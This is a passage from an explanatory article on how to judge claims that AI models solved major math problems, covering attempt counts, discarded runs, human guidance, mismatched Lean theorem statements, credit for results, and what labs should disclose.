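| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted |
| A repository that no AI laboratory controls | OpenAI's own page on GitHub, while it looked for alternatives |
| A computer-checkable proof where possible | Lean proofs for many results, with more to follow |

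*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This is a strong claim of autonomy because it leaves little room for the coaching that took place in First Proof. The claim would be easier to check with the prompts and full outputs for a random sample of results.

If each set solved one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of its attempts (372 of 4,000). Some sets contain several proofs of the same result, so dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000, which gives 18%, would be misleading. Both percentages are difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the other problems were.

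### Who gets the credit

In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited a new result to a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude's help. The headline of Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) credited the proof to Claude. That proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean and passed six proof checkers. Readers can't learn from either headline who suggested the approach or how often a person redirected the model.

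The difference matters commercially because the proof became public the day after Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market. Investors might value a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis alone quite differently from one that can do so with a gifted mathematician's guidance.

On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. It credited an internal Claude model with the paper and the Lean proof, while its researchers read and confirmed the work and improved the presentation. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check in which auditors rebuilt the proof separately, ran it through three checking programs, and confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem.

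That last step matters because a proof checker only confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file. About 38 of 290 Lean files in OpenAI's October release did not state the same theorem as the accompanying paper, according to Novaknown, a little-known news site. Someone has to compare the statement in the file with the one in the paper, which is far less work than reading the proof.

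A solution credited to an AI can also be correct but already published. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions in the literature, which is useful but different from proving a new theorem. The mathematician who runs the list called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

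### What discarded attempts change

A computer-checked proof is no less correct if the model failed 500 times first, because its correctness depends only on whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Picking the best of many results does, however, inflate leaderboard scores.

The distinction depends on reliable checking. If 3,600 of 4,000 attempts end in a wrong proof and a reviewer accepts 1% of those, about 36 wrong proofs will get through. So when only people or language models have reviewed a proof, readers should want to know how many attempts there were. With a sound proof checker and a correctly stated theorem, practically no wrong proofs should get through.

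Discarded attempts always matter for claims about success rates. A laboratory that says its model "can solve problems that have been open for decades" has shown that it can solve some of them. Someone who wants to try the model on their own problem needs to know whether it solves 2% or 60% of comparable problems.

Failed attempts also affect the cost. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find its ten summer solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 per solution. If the rumour of 500 attempts is right and each failure cost as much as a success, the whole effort cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. A failure could easily have cost more than a success, because a model may keep working until it reaches a limit.

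How much discarded attempts weaken a claim of autonomy depends on why people discarded them. If a proof checker rejected them, no human judgement was involved, and the whole search can reasonably count as the AI's work. If an expert read five drafts and saw that the third had a promising idea, the expert did part of the research. People also did part of the research if they used earlier failures to write a better prompt.

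### Records of who did what

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced Aletheia, proposes a standard way to report how much an AI did on its own. It suggests rating each result separately for autonomy and for mathematical novelty. Separate ratings can show that a result was highly autonomous but fairly minor, or important but largely human.

The paper also proposes "human-AI interaction cards", which set out the important exchanges between the people and the model behind a result. A mathematician reading one can see whether the central idea first appeared in a prompt or in the model's answer, which a phrase such as "with limited human supervision" doesn't show.

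A card has the same weakness as an operator's log of accepted results. The laboratory decides which exchanges were important, and a card for a solved problem does not cover the unsolved ones. DeepMind partly avoided this weakness by reporting on a whole collection, which lets readers see how rarely its system succeeded. It ran the system on 700 conjectures that the Erdős list marked as open and addressed 13 of them, eight by finding an existing solution in the literature.

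### What a reader needs to know

To judge a claim that an AI chose or worked alone, a reader needs the answers to these questions:

1. What exactly did the AI do without a person, and what share of complete cases does that cover?
2. Who chose the problem or the pool of candidates, and what did they already know?
3. How many cases, problems and runs were there, including failures and abandoned attempts?
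4. What did people type, and did they change it after seeing results?
5. Who picked the result that the organisation published or used, and by what test?
6. What did people edit, add or promote afterwards?
7. Who outside the organisation has checked the answers?

The sixth question would have revealed heating at TikTok, and the first would have been enough for Nate. The AI Scientist paper answers most of the questions well, but its answer to the third is incomplete because it leaves out the number of runs.

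Organisations have given several reasons for disclosing less, including competition. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning from users. The concern is real because rivals can train their own models on such text. A summary or a confidential audit may be a fair compromise. The concern is weaker for a count of attempts, which gives a competitor very little to copy.

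Others say they did not set out to measure the missing figure, as Yamada and colleagues said of the success rate. That is acceptable if the paper also avoids suggesting a rate, and theirs did. TikTok's reply that few videos were involved is weaker, because the company chose a measure that made heating look rare and gave no reason for hiding which videos staff had promoted.

Information left out because of haste is the hardest to supply later. A company that kept its prompts and failure counts can publish them a year after the event, but if nobody saved the transcripts, even a company that wants to be open can offer only its employees' recollections.
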